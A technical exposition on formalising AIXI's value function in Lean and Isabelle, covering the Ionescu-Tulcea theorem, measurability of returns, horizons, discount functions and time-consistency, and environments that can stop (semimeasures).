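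4. Repeat the argument from the history $a_1e_1$ to find $a_2e_2$, and so on. The result is an infinite history $\omega$ such that every $A_n$ has probability at least $\delta$ after every finite beginning of $\omega$.
5. Each $A_n$ depends only on the first $t$ cycles, for some $t$. After $t$ cycles of $\omega$, its probability is therefore either 0 or 1. It is at least $\delta$, so it is 1, and $\omega$ belongs to $A_n$.

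For general measurable spaces, the sum in step 1 becomes an integral, and step 2 needs the dominated convergence theorem to exchange the limit and the integral. Uniqueness follows from the standard result that two probability measures are equal if they agree on a generating family closed under intersection.

When there are finitely many actions and percepts, a shorter argument avoids probabilities. If every $A_n$ is non-empty, some first pair $a_1e_1$ begins a member of every $A_n$, because there are only finitely many pairs. Repeating this choice gives a history that belongs to every $A_n$. So the intersection can be empty only if some $A_n$ is empty, and any consistent assignment of probabilities to cylinders extends to a measure. The argument fails if a percept can be any natural number, because the events "the first percept is greater than $n$" are all non-empty but no history belongs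 to all of them.

The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem also handles that case and places no conditions on the spaces $X_n$. The Daniell–Kolmogorov theorem starts from any consistent family of finite-dimensional distributions, but it requires spaces with a suitable topology, as Hölzl (2017) notes in *Markov Processes in Isabelle/HOL*.

### What Marion had to change for Lean

Some of Marion's biggest obstacles came from the most basic parts of the theorem, particularly the composition of many kernels in $\kappa_0\otimes\cdots\otimes\kappa_{n-1}$. This product needs no brackets on paper, but in Lean $(X\times Y)\times Z$ and $X\times(Y\times Z)$ are different types, so the two ways of bracketing three kernels produce objects that can't be compared directly. Degenne makes the same point about Mathlib's composition-product, where a given choice of types for the three kernels allows only one of the two bracketings.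 Inserting explicit conversions fixes this, but every later statement then has to include them.

The indices also make types harder to match. An infinite sequence in Lean is a function whose value at $n$ has type $X_n$, and Lean doesn't automatically treat two of these types as equal even when their indices are equal numbers. Marion's example is $X_{n+1-1}$ and $X_n$. Another is $X_{1+n}$ and $X_{n+1}$, because $1+n=n+1$ needs a proof by induction, which the type checker doesn't supply. For AIXI, every $X_n$ is the same type $\mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{E}$, so the problem doesn't arise for single cycles. It remains for finite histories, because their type includes their length.

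Marion replaced the dots with a family of kernels, `partialTraj`, written here as $\eta_{a,b}$. Each one takes a history up to time $a$ and returns a distribution over histories up to time $b$, *including* the part already given. If $b\le a$, it just truncates the history. Otherwise, it follows the recursion

$$\eta_{a,b+1}=\text{draw a history from }\eta_{a,b}\text{, then append a step drawn from }\kappa_b.$$

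The output of $\eta_{a,b}$ now has exactly the type that $\eta_{b,c}$ takes as input, so a short theorem can state, without type conversions, that running to $b$ and then to $c$ is the same as running straight to $c$. Another theorem, the general form of the consistency check for cylinders, shows that truncating the output of $\eta_{a,c}$ to time $b$ gives $\eta_{a,b}$.

The proof needed a similar change. Fixing the first coordinate, as in step 3 of the proof, leaves sequences indexed by $1,2,3,\ldots$, and fixing the next leaves sequences indexed by $2,3,\ldots$. Each index set would be a new type in Lean, and using a number as an index would require a proof that it is large enough. Marion instead defined every function on the full space of sequences and integrated out only the coordinates between two times, leaving the others as parameters.

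Hölzl had already formalised the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, in about 340 lines including the constructions it needs. The proof also uses Carathéodory's theorem, and it gets the infinite sequence from the axiom of dependent choice, which allows an endless series of choices, each depending on the earlier ones. Isabelle/HOL has no dependent types, so the difficulties with indexed types do not arise. The version in the Isabelle source file *Projective-Family* allows a different measurable space at each index, as long as all the elements have a common type. This is slightly more general than Marion's description of the result as a measure on sequences in a single space $X$, and it is general enough for AIXI.

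The more important difference for AIXI is where the process can start. Hölzl's theorem produces one measure, starting from the empty history. To start from a given past, one defines new kernels that prepend it to their input, applies the theorem again, and proves that the resulting measure depends measurably on that past. Hölzl does this for processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Marion's theorem gives a kernel, `traj`, for every starting time. Mathlib's documentation page *Ionescu-Tulcea theorem* describes `traj` as the extension of the finite compositions to infinite sequences.

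### A value at every history

Let $T_t$ be Marion's kernel for histories of $t$ cycles. Given such a history $h$, it returns a distribution over infinite histories that begin with $h$. The value of policy $\pi$ at $h$ is then

$$V^\pi_\nu(h)=\int\Big(\sum_{k>t}\gamma_k\,r_k(\omega)\Big)\,T_t(h,d\omega),$$

where $r_k(\omega)$ is the reward at time $k$ in the infinite history $\omega$, and the weights $\gamma_k\ge0$ have a finite sum. The formula doesn't divide by $\nu^\pi(h)$, so it also works when the policy would never have produced $h$.

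In the earlier two-cycle example, conditioning $\nu^\pi$ on "R, reward 0.4" gave every policy that starts with L a value of 0 after that history. The kernel starts from the given history, so if such a policy takes L next, it gets the correct value, 0.5.

One could instead build a single measure on infinite histories and condition it afterwards. Mathlib has a construction for this. The Lean community's *Regular conditional probability distribution* describes a kernel that matches the conditional expectation only at *almost* every point. The measure doesn't determine the kernel's values at histories of probability zero. The construction also requires the random variable to take values in a standard Borel space, a class that includes finite sets and the real numbers but not every measurable space. Marion proved that the two approaches agree at almost every history, in the sense that the conditional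 expectation of an integrable function given the first $b$ cycles equals its integral against $T_b$.

One step in that proof was unexpectedly difficult. Almost every continuation drawn from $T_b(x)$ should begin with $x$, but this can't be proved in Lean for arbitrary spaces because the set of histories that differ from $x$ may not be measurable. Marion instead used a lemma about the joint distribution of a history and its continuation. The problem doesn't arise for AIXI with finitely many actions and percepts, because every set of finite histories of a given length is then measurable.

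The choice also matters to anyone building on Lean Machine Learning. Lean Machine Learning encourages users to prove theorems about any random actions and percepts with the right conditional distributions, since all such sequences have the same joint distribution by a uniqueness theorem. That is enough for the expected return from the start, but a value at every history needs the `traj` kernel from LeanBandits. That kernel starts from at least one completed cycle, so the value at the empty history needs a separate definition, for which the code provides `trajMeasure`.

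### The return is measurable when actions and percepts are finite

The integral is the expected return only if the return is a measurable function of the infinite history. Lean accepts the formula without a proof of this, but it defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, so every policy would have value 0 if the return weren't integrable.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and write $G(\omega)=\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k r_k(\omega)$ for the return from the start. The proof has three steps:

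1. The reward $r_k$ depends only on the first $k$ cycles. There are finitely many histories of that length, so for any set $B$ of real numbers, the event $r_k\in B$ is a finite union of cylinder sets. Hence $r_k$ is measurable.
2. The partial return $G_n=\gamma_1r_1+\cdots+\gamma_nr_n$ depends only on the first $n$ cycles, so it is measurable for the same reason.
3. The partial returns never decrease, and they converge to $G$. So $G>c$ holds exactly when $G_n>c$ for some $n$, and the event $\{G>c\}$ is a countable union of measurable events. This is true for every $c$, so $G$ is measurable.

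The return is also bounded by the sum of the weights, so it is integrable. The same holds for the return after a history of $t$ cycles, which omits the first $t$ rewards. Finiteness matters only in steps 1 and 2, where it makes every reward function measurable. With infinitely many percepts, a proof may need to assume separately that the reward function is measurable. In Lean, step 1 is replaced by the LeanBandits lemma that the reward at each time is a measurable function of the infinite history.

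In the coin-toss environment with weights $\gamma_k=2^{-k}$, the return is the number whose binary digits after the point are the rewards. Its distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so describing the full distribution involves Lebesgue measure even in this simple environment. The expected return is 1/2, and computing it takes much less machinery.

### Defining the value without measure theory

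The expected reward at time $k$ depends only on histories of length $k$, and there are finitely many of those. So one can compute the expected reward for each time separately, and then add them up. For a history $h$ of $t$ cycles,

$$V^\pi_\nu(h)=\sum_{k=t+1}^{\infty}\gamma_k\sum_{h'}p(h'\mid h)\,r(e_k).$$

The inner sum runs over the histories $h'$ of length $k$ that begin with $h$, and $e_k$ is the last percept of $h'$. The weight $p(h'\mid h)$ is the product of the one-step probabilities from time $t+1$ to time $k$, so it again involves no division.

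Each inner sum has finitely many terms and lies between 0 and 1, so the outer series converges whenever the weights $\gamma_k$ have a finite sum. A formaliser still has to prove convergence, because Lean's infinite sum is defined even for a divergent series. The definition needs no sigma-algebra or measure on infinite histories. For the coin-toss environment, every inner sum is 1/2, and the series is $\sum_k 2^{-k}\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$.

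The series and the integral give the same value. Their truncations after time $n$ agree because the partial return depends on finitely many cycles, and each remainder is at most $\gamma_{n+1}+\gamma_{n+2}+\cdots$, which tends to 0. The series is still defined when the environment's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than 1, which Markov kernels don't allow.

The series is therefore enough to define the value for discounted rewards. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, the same method works for any utility function $u$ on infinite histories that can be approximated to any desired accuracy from finitely many cycles. One extends each history of length $n$ to an infinite history in an arbitrary way, averages $u$ over the results, and takes the limit as $n$ grows.

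Averaging over finite histories doesn't work for utilities that depend on the infinite future as a whole. Suppose an agent gets utility 1 if infinitely many rewards of 1 arrive, and 0 otherwise. This is a *tail event*, meaning that changing finitely many cycles never affects whether it occurs. No finite history constrains the utility, so the averages depend entirely on how one extends the histories. They are 0 if every history is extended with zeros and 1 if every history is extended with ones. The long-run average reward has the same problem.

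One can still write a formula for the probability of this event by taking the probability that a reward of 1 arrives between times $n$ and $m$, letting $m$ go to infinity, and then letting $n$ go to infinity. But another utility may need another formula, and proving that all these formulas are consistent amounts to constructing the measure. Once the measure is constructed, the single definition $\int u(\omega)\,T_t(h,d\omega)$ covers every bounded measurable utility.

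Another Isabelle source file, *Independent-Family*, includes Kolmogorov's 0–1 law, under which every tail event of independent trials has probability 0 or 1. The law applies to the coin-toss environment, but not to AIXI's environments in general. For example, if an environment tosses a fair coin once to decide whether every reward will be 1 or 0, the probability of infinitely many rewards of 1 is 1/2.

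The series therefore saves the most work in a proof assistant without a library for infinite processes. Lean and Isabelle already have a proof of the hard theorem, so using the integral there mainly adds the short measurability proof above. A Lean development could define the value by the series, which is easier to compute with, and prove once that it equals the integral against `traj`.

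## Choosing a horizon and a discount function

The series and the integral that define the value both use weights $\gamma_k$ with a finite sum. Hutter's one-line equation has no weights and adds up the rewards until a last cycle $m$, so an agent without a last cycle needs another rule. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in every cycle and one that gets it in every second cycle both have an infinite undiscounted total, so that total can't rank them. In the 2007 exposition, Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

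Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use a small environment that shows how much depends on this choice. In each cycle the agent either waits, for a reward of 0, or cashes in. Cashing in at time $t$ gives a reward of $t/(t+1)$, so 1/2 at time 1, 2/3 at time 2 and 3/4 at time 3. The agent can cash in only once, and every later reward is 0.

### A fixed lifetime

With a lifetime of $m$ cycles and finitely many percepts, the value is a finite sum, so there is no convergence to prove. The formaliser only has to decide whether the reward in cycle $m$ counts. The text of Leike's thesis puts the last reward that counts at time $m-1$, but its table of discount functions puts it at time $m$.

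The best plan in the cash-in environment is to wait until time $m$. This is sensible if $m$ is known, but people often decide how long to run a system by looking at how well it performs. Letting $m$ go to infinity doesn't help, because the best plans converge to waiting forever, which earns nothing.

Hutter gives a more striking example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". Each cycle of work gives reward 0, but after $s$ consecutive cycles of work the agent can take $s^2$ cycles of holiday, with reward 1 each. The best plan is to work for 10 cycles and rest for 100 when $m=110$, and to work for 100 and rest for 10,000 when $m=10{,}100$. In the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing, although alternating two cycles of work with four of holiday would earn an average of 2/3 per cycle.

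For $m=\infty$, Hutter also proposes defining the agent to take any action that is best for arbitrarily large lifetimes. Such an action always exists when there are finitely many actions, so a proof assistant would accept this definition. In the cash-in environment, however, waiting is the best action at time $t$ for every lifetime longer than $t$, so this agent never cashes in.

### A horizon that moves with the agent

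Chess programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead. An agent that similarly looks $h$ cycles ahead maximises the total reward from time $t$ to time $t+h-1$, then from $t+1$ to $t+h$ in the next cycle. Each value is again a finite sum.

With $h=2$, the agent in the cash-in environment compares 1/2 now with 2/3 in the next cycle, and waits. At time 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It always intends to cash in one cycle later and never does. Lattimore and Hutter think such failures are rare in game-playing programs, presumably because few games have rewards structured this way.

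The recursive equation for $V_k$ uses the value at time $k+1$ with the *same* last cycle $m$, but an agent with a moving horizon maximises a sum with a later last cycle at time $k+1$. A formal definition therefore needs two indices, $V_{k,m}$, and a policy that takes the first action of each successive plan. Hutter's theorem that no other policy has a higher value applies only when $m$ is constant.

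An agent could instead foresee its own changes of plan. Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each time as a separate player in a game, and prove that the game has an equilibrium, a policy from which no single player gains by deviating. The equilibrium need not be unique. The cash-in environment with $h=2$ has two, cashing in at odd times and cashing in at even times. One earns 1/2 and the other 2/3, so a definition based on equilibria would need a rule for choosing between them.

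### Long-run average reward

The limit of the average reward over the first $m$ cycles may not exist as $m$ grows, so it can't always be used to define value, even though the average always lies between 0 and 1. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives a counterexample in which the rewards start with one 1, two 0s, four 1s and eight 0s, and each run is twice as long as the one before.

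| Cycles so far | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1/3 | 5/7 | 1/3 | 21/31 | 1/3 |

The average is exactly 1/3 after every run of 0s and approaches 2/3 at the ends of the runs of 1s. A short program can print this sequence, so AIXI's class of environments includes it, and nobody can prove that the limit exists for every environment in the class.

The lower limit always exists, and here it is 1/3. A definition that uses it must specify whether to take the expectation before or after the lower limit. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets this sequence or the opposite one, with 0s and 1s exchanged. The expected reward is 1/2 in every cycle, so the lower limit of the expected average is 1/2. But the lower limit of the average is 1/3 for either sequence, so its expectation is 1/3.

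Like a tail event, average reward also doesn't depend on any finite stretch of time. In the cash-in environment, every policy has an average of 0, including the policy that waits forever. This problem remains even when the limit exists, so average reward is a poor basis for saying what AIXI should do next.

### A summable discount

A *discount function* assigns each time $t$ a weight $\gamma_t\ge0$, such that the weights have a finite sum. Let $h$ be a history of $t-1$ cycles, so that the next reward arrives at time $t$. The *discount tail* $\Gamma_t$ and the normalised value are

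$$\Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k,\qquad V^\pi_\nu(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the continuations of $h$. As before, the value exists because the weights have a finite sum and the rewards are bounded. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the normalised value.

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ never changes which action is best, since it affects all actions equally, but it makes values at different ages comparable. With $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, all the rewards after the first 20 cycles are together worth at most a millionth before division. The normaliser also appears in the recursion. For general discounts, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the value of taking action $a$ after $h$ as

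$$V^\pi_\nu(ha)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)\big[\gamma_t\,r(e)+\Gamma_{t+1}V^\pi_\nu(hae)\big].$$

The fractions $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ and $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ add up to 1, so the bracket averages the next reward with the value of everything after it.

Leike and Hutter allow $\Gamma_t=0$ and set the value to 0 in that case. The same definition therefore covers a finite lifetime, where $\gamma_t=1$ up to time $m$ and 0 afterwards. After time $m$ every policy has value 0, so every action is optimal. In Lean, $x/0=0$ by convention, so the definition needs no separate clause for $\Gamma_t=0$.

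Lean assigns the value 0 to a divergent sum, which is more dangerous here because setting $\gamma_t=1$ or $\gamma_t=1/t$ for all $t$ would make $\Gamma_t=0$ and every policy optimal. The definition should therefore require a proof that the weights are summable.

One can also restrict the environments instead of weighting the rewards. Lattimore and Hutter allow this if the expected reward still to come tends to 0 over time under every policy. AIXI's usual class of environments doesn't qualify, because it contains one that gives a reward of 1 in every cycle.

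### How far ahead the agent looks

Every discount function limits how far ahead the agent effectively plans. Leike defines the *effective horizon* $H_t(\varepsilon)$ as the smallest $k$ with $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon$. Rewards from time $t+k$ onwards then have at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. Such a $k$ exists whenever $\Gamma_t>0$ and $\varepsilon>0$, because the tails of a convergent series tend to 0.

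Two discount functions can agree at time 1 and behave very differently later. For $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$, each weight equals $1/t-1/(t+1)$, so the tail sum from time $t$ onward telescopes to $1/t$.

| | $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$ | $\gamma_t=1/(t(t+1))$ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount tail $\Gamma_t$ | $2^{1-t}$ | $1/t$ |
| Share of the next reward, $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ | 1/2 | $1/(t+1)$ |
| Effective horizon for $\varepsilon=1/2$ | 1 | $t$ |
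| Effective horizon for $\varepsilon=1/100$ | 7 | $99t$ |

Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.5 now and a reward of 0.9 ten cycles later. With weights $2^{-t}$, it takes the 0.5 at every time $t$. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, it takes the 0.5 at time 1 but waits for the 0.9 at time 100, because $0.9/(110\cdot111)$ is larger than $0.5/(100\cdot101)$.

Hutter prefers a horizon that grows with the agent's age because a constant horizon has to be picked in advance and will be too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He compares the growing horizon to people, who at age $k$ seldom plan more than the next $k$ years. In the 2007 exposition he favours a more extreme choice, $\gamma_t=2^{-K(t)}$, where $K(t)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $t$. Its effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

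The computability condition on $\gamma$ affects which theorems apply. Leike and Hutter require only that a program can approximate $\gamma$ from below, which allows $2^{-K(t)}$, but Leike's thesis requires $\gamma$ to be computable, which excludes it.

A misprint could also go unnoticed when formalising the effective horizon. Kim and Lee's appendix starts the sum for $\Gamma_t$ at $k=1$ instead of $k=t$, so $\Gamma_t is the same number at every time. Lean would accept this definition, and the recursion above would still hold. But $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ would always be 1, so no $k$ would satisfy the condition for $\varepsilon<1$. Lean's library defines the minimum of an empty set of natural numbers as 0, so every effective horizon would be 0.

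Hutter proves that if the weights never increase, and the average reward and the discounted value both converge as time passes, then they converge to the same number. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, one converges exactly when the other does. Neither converges for the doubling sequence, whose discounted value exists at every time but is 2/3 at the start of each run of 1s and 1/3 at the start of each run of 0s. With geometric weights, the average can converge when the discounted value does not. The rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have an average of 1/2, but weights $2^{-t}$ give them a value that alternates between 2/3 and 1/3.

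### Weights on times and weights on delays

The weight $\gamma_t$ is attached to the date $t$ and doesn't change as the agent gets older. Economists and psychologists often attach weights to delays instead, so that a reward $d$ steps away has weight $w_d$ whatever the date, but this can make an agent change its plans.

Suppose a reward $d$ steps away has weight $w_d=1/(1+d)^2$, and the agent must choose between a reward of 0.6 and a reward of 0.9 one step later. When the smaller reward is 5 steps away, the agent plans to wait for the larger one, because $0.9/49\approx0.0184$ exceeds $0.6/36\approx0.0167$. It switches to the smaller reward when that reward is 3 steps away, because $0.6/16=0.0375$ exceeds $0.9/25=0.036$. It still prefers the smaller reward when the choice is immediate, because 0.6 exceeds $0.9/4=0.225$.

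These weights have a finite sum, so every value exists. Assigning the same weights to fixed times instead of distances removes the reversal. With $\gamma_t=1/t^2$, an agent at time 1 uses the same weights as before, since a reward at distance $d$ arrives at time $1+d$. It prefers a reward of 0.9 at time 7 to one of 0.6 at time 6, and it keeps that preference at time 6 because it still compares $0.9/49$ with $0.6/36$.

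People show the same reversal. Lattimore and Hutter cite an experiment in which many preferred \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but preferred \$100 today to \$110 tomorrow.

Geometric weights can be read as weights on absolute times or on delays, because $\gamma^{t+d}=\gamma^t\gamma^d$ and the factor $\gamma^t$ is the same for every future reward. Hyperbolic weights such as $1/(1+d)$ don't factor this way. As *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) explains, Bellman's principle then fails, so the remainder of an optimal plan need not be optimal when the agent reaches it. The recursion for the value relies on that principle. With weights on delays, a formal value function would need an extra argument for the time from which the agent judges the rewards.

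### Which discount schemes are time-consistent

Lattimore and Hutter represent both kinds of weights, and those in between, with a table of numbers $d^k_t$, where $d^k_t$ is the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. Weights on dates have the form $d^k_t=\gamma_t$, and weights on delays have the form $d^k_t=w_{t-k}$. A scheme is *time-consistent* if, in every environment and after every history, the weights from any two times up to the current one lead to the same action.

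Their theorem has these hypotheses:

- There are finitely many actions and observations. A reward can be any real number from 0 to 1, and the history and the latest action determine it.
- The environment is a probability distribution, so it never stops. Environments that can stop are a separate source of inconsistency.
- All weights lie between 0 and 1, and for each $k$ at least one weight $d^k_t$ with $t\ge k$ is positive.
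- For every policy and every $k$, the expected value of the rewards after time $t$ tends to 0 as $t$ grows. Summable weights guarantee this.

Under these hypotheses, a scheme is time-consistent if and only if for each $k$ there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all }t\ge k.$$

If the weights are proportional, all values change by the same factor, so the same policies are optimal. For the converse, Lattimore and Hutter offer the agent a reward $r_1$ at time $t_1$ or a reward $r_2$ at time $t_2$, and choose the amounts so that the agent is indifferent under the weights used at time 1. A time-consistent agent must also be indifferent at time $k$, so the weights on $t_1$ and $t_2$ have the same ratio at time $k$ as at time 1.

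If the weights depend only on delay, consistency requires each $w_{d+1}$ to be the same multiple of $w_d$, so geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme of that kind. Robert Strotz proved this in 1955 in another setting. In general, every consistent scheme assigns a fixed weight to each date, up to scaling.

Someone formalising the theorem would have to change three details. One is that the definition compares single actions. An arbitrary rule picks among tied policies, so two proportional schemes could break a tie differently and choose different actions. The definition should instead compare sets of optimal policies, as the proof does.

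Lattimore and Hutter list the fixed lifetime as a consistent scheme, but the positivity hypothesis excludes it because it has no positive weights after its last cycle. Dropping that hypothesis and requiring $\alpha_k>0$ allows the fixed lifetime. If $\alpha_k$ could be 0, the condition would also allow an agent that suddenly gives rewards no weight.

AIXI's set of percepts is finite, so it allows only finitely many rewards, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ can't be chosen freely. The argument still works if the environment gives a reward of 1 with probability $r_1$ or $r_2$, and 0 otherwise.

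Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the resulting loss by the total change in the weights from one time to the next, plus a remainder for the distant future. Rounding errors in geometric weights therefore reduce the value only slightly.

### What the definition takes as input

A formal value function should take as parameters a function $\gamma$ from times to real numbers, a proof that $\gamma$ is never negative, and a proof that its sum is finite. The length of the history determines the current time. Assumptions such as $\Gamma_t>0$ or the computability of $\gamma$ belong in the theorems that use them, because requiring $\Gamma_t>0$ in the definition would exclude finite lifetimes.

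Fixing $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ would simplify the recursion, because $\gamma_t/\Gamma_t$ is then always $1-\gamma$ and no longer depends on the agent's age. Some results need geometric discounting or something close to it. Kim and Lee prove that an agent that learns to predict its own future rewards, without modelling the environment, eventually comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best value. Their main proof assumes geometric discounting. An appendix extends it to discounts for which $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ eventually stays below some number less than 1, which keeps the effective horizon bounded. The extension does not cover the weights $1/(t(t+1))$. The proof requires the weight beyond the next $L$ steps, for a fixed $L$, to be a small share of the remaining weight, but for these weights that share is $t/(t+L)$, which tends to 1 as the agent ages.

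*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) has a similar limitation. For geometric discounting, it constructs a policy whose shortfall from the best value, averaged over time, tends to 0 in every computable deterministic environment. For at least one other discount function, no policy achieves this.

Other results exclude geometric discounting. Hutter points out that for any fixed $\gamma<1$, an agent that chooses among slot machines to maximise expected discounted reward under its beliefs can settle permanently on an inferior machine. With weights $1/t^2$, some policies eventually do as well on such problems as an agent that knew the machines from the start.

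## Environments that can stop, and the two value functions that treat them differently

Summable weights keep every value finite, but they don't determine which rewards count when an interaction stops. This question doesn't arise in Lattimore and Hutter's theorem on consistent discounting, which assumes that the environment never stops. The definition of AIXI's value function must specify which rewards count, because AIXI's belief includes environments that do stop.

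### Why AIXI's belief includes them

A program can print a few percepts and then compute forever without printing another. For any program $p$, one can build an environment that gives one percept, runs $p$, and gives further percepts only after $p$ halts. This environment stops giving percepts exactly when $p$ never halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given environment ever stops giving percepts would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

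It is also impossible to write a list of never-silent programs that includes at least one for each computable environment. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, uses functions on the natural numbers to explain why. If a computable list $f_1,f_2,\ldots$ contained every computable function that is defined everywhere, and nothing else, then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would also be computable and defined everywhere. But $g$ differs from each $f_n$ at $n$, so it can't be on the list.

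A similar argument works for environments. It adapts a proof that Sterkenburg credits to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. We ignore the actions and let each percept be a bit.

1. Suppose a computable list $\nu_1,\nu_2,\ldots$ contained every computable measure and nothing else. Then a program could compute the mixture $\xi=\sum_i2^{-i}\nu_i$ to any accuracy.
2. Build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which $\xi$ gives a conditional probability below 0.6. At least one of the two bits has probability 1/2 or less, so a program can always find one.
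3. The mixture then gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $0.6^t$, which tends to 0.
4. But the sequence is computable, so some $\nu_i$ on the list gives it probability 1. The mixture therefore gives the first $t$ bits at least $2^{-i}$ for every $t$, which is a contradiction.

The solution is to list all programs, including those that stop producing output. The resulting mixture covers every computable environment, but many of its members are semimeasures, and so is the mixture.

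### Two definitions of the loss

After history $h$ and action $a$, the probability that no percept follows is

$$\delta_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\nu(e\mid ha).$$

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this the instantaneous measure loss. Wyeth and Hutter define *semimeasure loss* without conditioning on the past. For a string $x$ over a finite alphabet $\mathcal{X}$,

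$$L_\nu(x)=\nu(x)-\sum_{b\in\mathcal{X}}\nu(xb).$$

Suppose $x$ has probability 0.5, and the conditional probabilities of the symbols that can follow it add up to 0.9. The conditional loss is then 0.1, and the semimeasure loss $L_\nu(x)$ is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, which is the probability that the whole sequence is exactly $x$. Adding $L_\nu$ over all finite strings gives the probability of ever stopping, but adding the conditional losses gives nothing meaningful.

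### A measure on finite and infinite histories together

An environment that can stop fails the consistency check for cylinder sets, so no measure on infinite histories can match its probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter therefore enlarge the set of outcomes to include the finite sequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses the same set, and reads $\nu(x)$ as the probability that a random sequence, finite or infinite, begins with $x$. Let $\langle x\rangle$ be the set of all finite and infinite sequences that begin with $x$, including $x$ itself. If $\nu$ is a semimeasure with $\nu(\epsilon)=1$, the extension theorem states that exactly one probability measure $P$ satisfies

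$$P(\langle x\rangle)=\nu(x)\quad\text{for every finite }x,\qquad\text{and it has}\qquad P(\{x\})=L_\nu(x).$$

The second equation follows from the first. The set $\langle x\rangle$ consists of $x$ itself and the disjoint sets $\langle xb\rangle$, so subtracting the probabilities of the sets $\langle xb\rangle$ from $\nu(x)$ leaves $L_\nu(x)$. Uniqueness follows as it does for cylinder sets, since any two sets $\langle x\rangle$ and $\langle y\rangle$ are nested or disjoint.

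Wyeth and Hutter use Carathéodory's theorem to show that $P$ exists, but give only the idea of the proof. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the paper as an early conference version without complete proofs. A formaliser can instead use the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which Lean and Isabelle already have. The formaliser assigns the missing probability to the stop symbol $\bot$ and lets $\bot$ repeat forever once it appears. The theorem then gives a measure on infinite sequences over $\mathcal{X}\cup\{\bot\}$, and deleting every $\bot$ from the sequences turns this measure into $P$.

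Wyeth and Hutter's binary example sets $\nu(\epsilon)=1$ and $\nu(x)=2^{-\ell(x)-1}$ for every longer string $x$, where $\ell(x)$ is its length. The two one-bit strings each have probability 1/4, so their total is 1/2 less than $\nu(\epsilon)$. No more probability is lost after that, because each nonempty string's probability equals the sum for its two one-bit extensions. So $P$ gives probability 1/2 to the empty sequence and spreads the other half uniformly over the infinite sequences.

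The theorem also extends $\nu$ to sets of infinite sequences. $P(S)$ plus the total probability of all finite $x$ whose infinite continuations all belong to $S$ gives $\nu(S)$. In the example, the set of sequences that begin with 0 and the set of those that begin with 1 each have value 1/4, but their union has value 1, because the missing half counts towards the union and not towards either part. Such a function is *superadditive*, meaning that the value of a union of disjoint sets is at least the sum of their values.

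$P$ is unique, but $\nu$ can have more than one superadditive extension. In the example, one could instead give the missing half to every set that contains all sequences whose second bit is 0. The only cylinder set that contains all of them is the whole space, so every cylinder keeps its value. The function remains superadditive because two disjoint sets can't both contain those sequences. But the event "the second bit is 0" now gets 3/4 instead of 1/4. Wyeth and Hutter point out that their extension need not be the only one, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* describes it as the unique "sensible" one. The formal theorem should therefore state that $P$ is unique, and the extension of $\nu$ should be a definition.

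### Encoding the missing probability

The stop symbol fits best with existing libraries, because it makes the environment's kernels Markov. In Lean, the percept type becomes an option type, with "none" for $\bot$. The policy must also be defined on histories that contain $\bot$, but any definition there will do. The completed history also records the last action, which received no percept. If the alphabet consists of action–percept pairs, as in Wyeth and Hutter's version, a stopped history ends with the last percept and omits that action.

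The stop symbol should be added after the mixture $\xi$ is formed, not to each environment beforehand. A stopping probability is a difference between two lower semicomputable numbers, meaning numbers that a program can approximate from below. Such a difference is not lower semicomputable in general, so an environment completed with the stop symbol can fall outside AIXI's class. Both orders give the same probabilities because $L_\nu$ is linear in $\nu$.

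Kernels of mass below 1 need no new symbol, and Mathlib's finite kernels allow them. A formaliser can write the value as a recursion or a series without further changes, but an integral over infinite histories needs more care. The part of $P$ that lies on infinite histories is a measure whose total mass is only the probability of never stopping, so integrating the return against it leaves out every reward from an interaction that eventually stops.

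*Solomonoff normalisation* removes the loss by scaling up the probabilities that remain:

$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(e\mid ha)=\frac{\nu(e\mid ha)}{\sum_{e'}\nu(e'\mid ha)}.$$

If the environment is certain to stop after $ha$, the quotient is $0/0$. Lean defines $0/0$ as 0, so every percept gets probability 0 and the result isn't a Markov kernel. The definition therefore needs an arbitrary distribution for this case. The case never arises for AIXI's $\xi$ when the percept set is finite, because $\xi$ gives every percept a positive probability.

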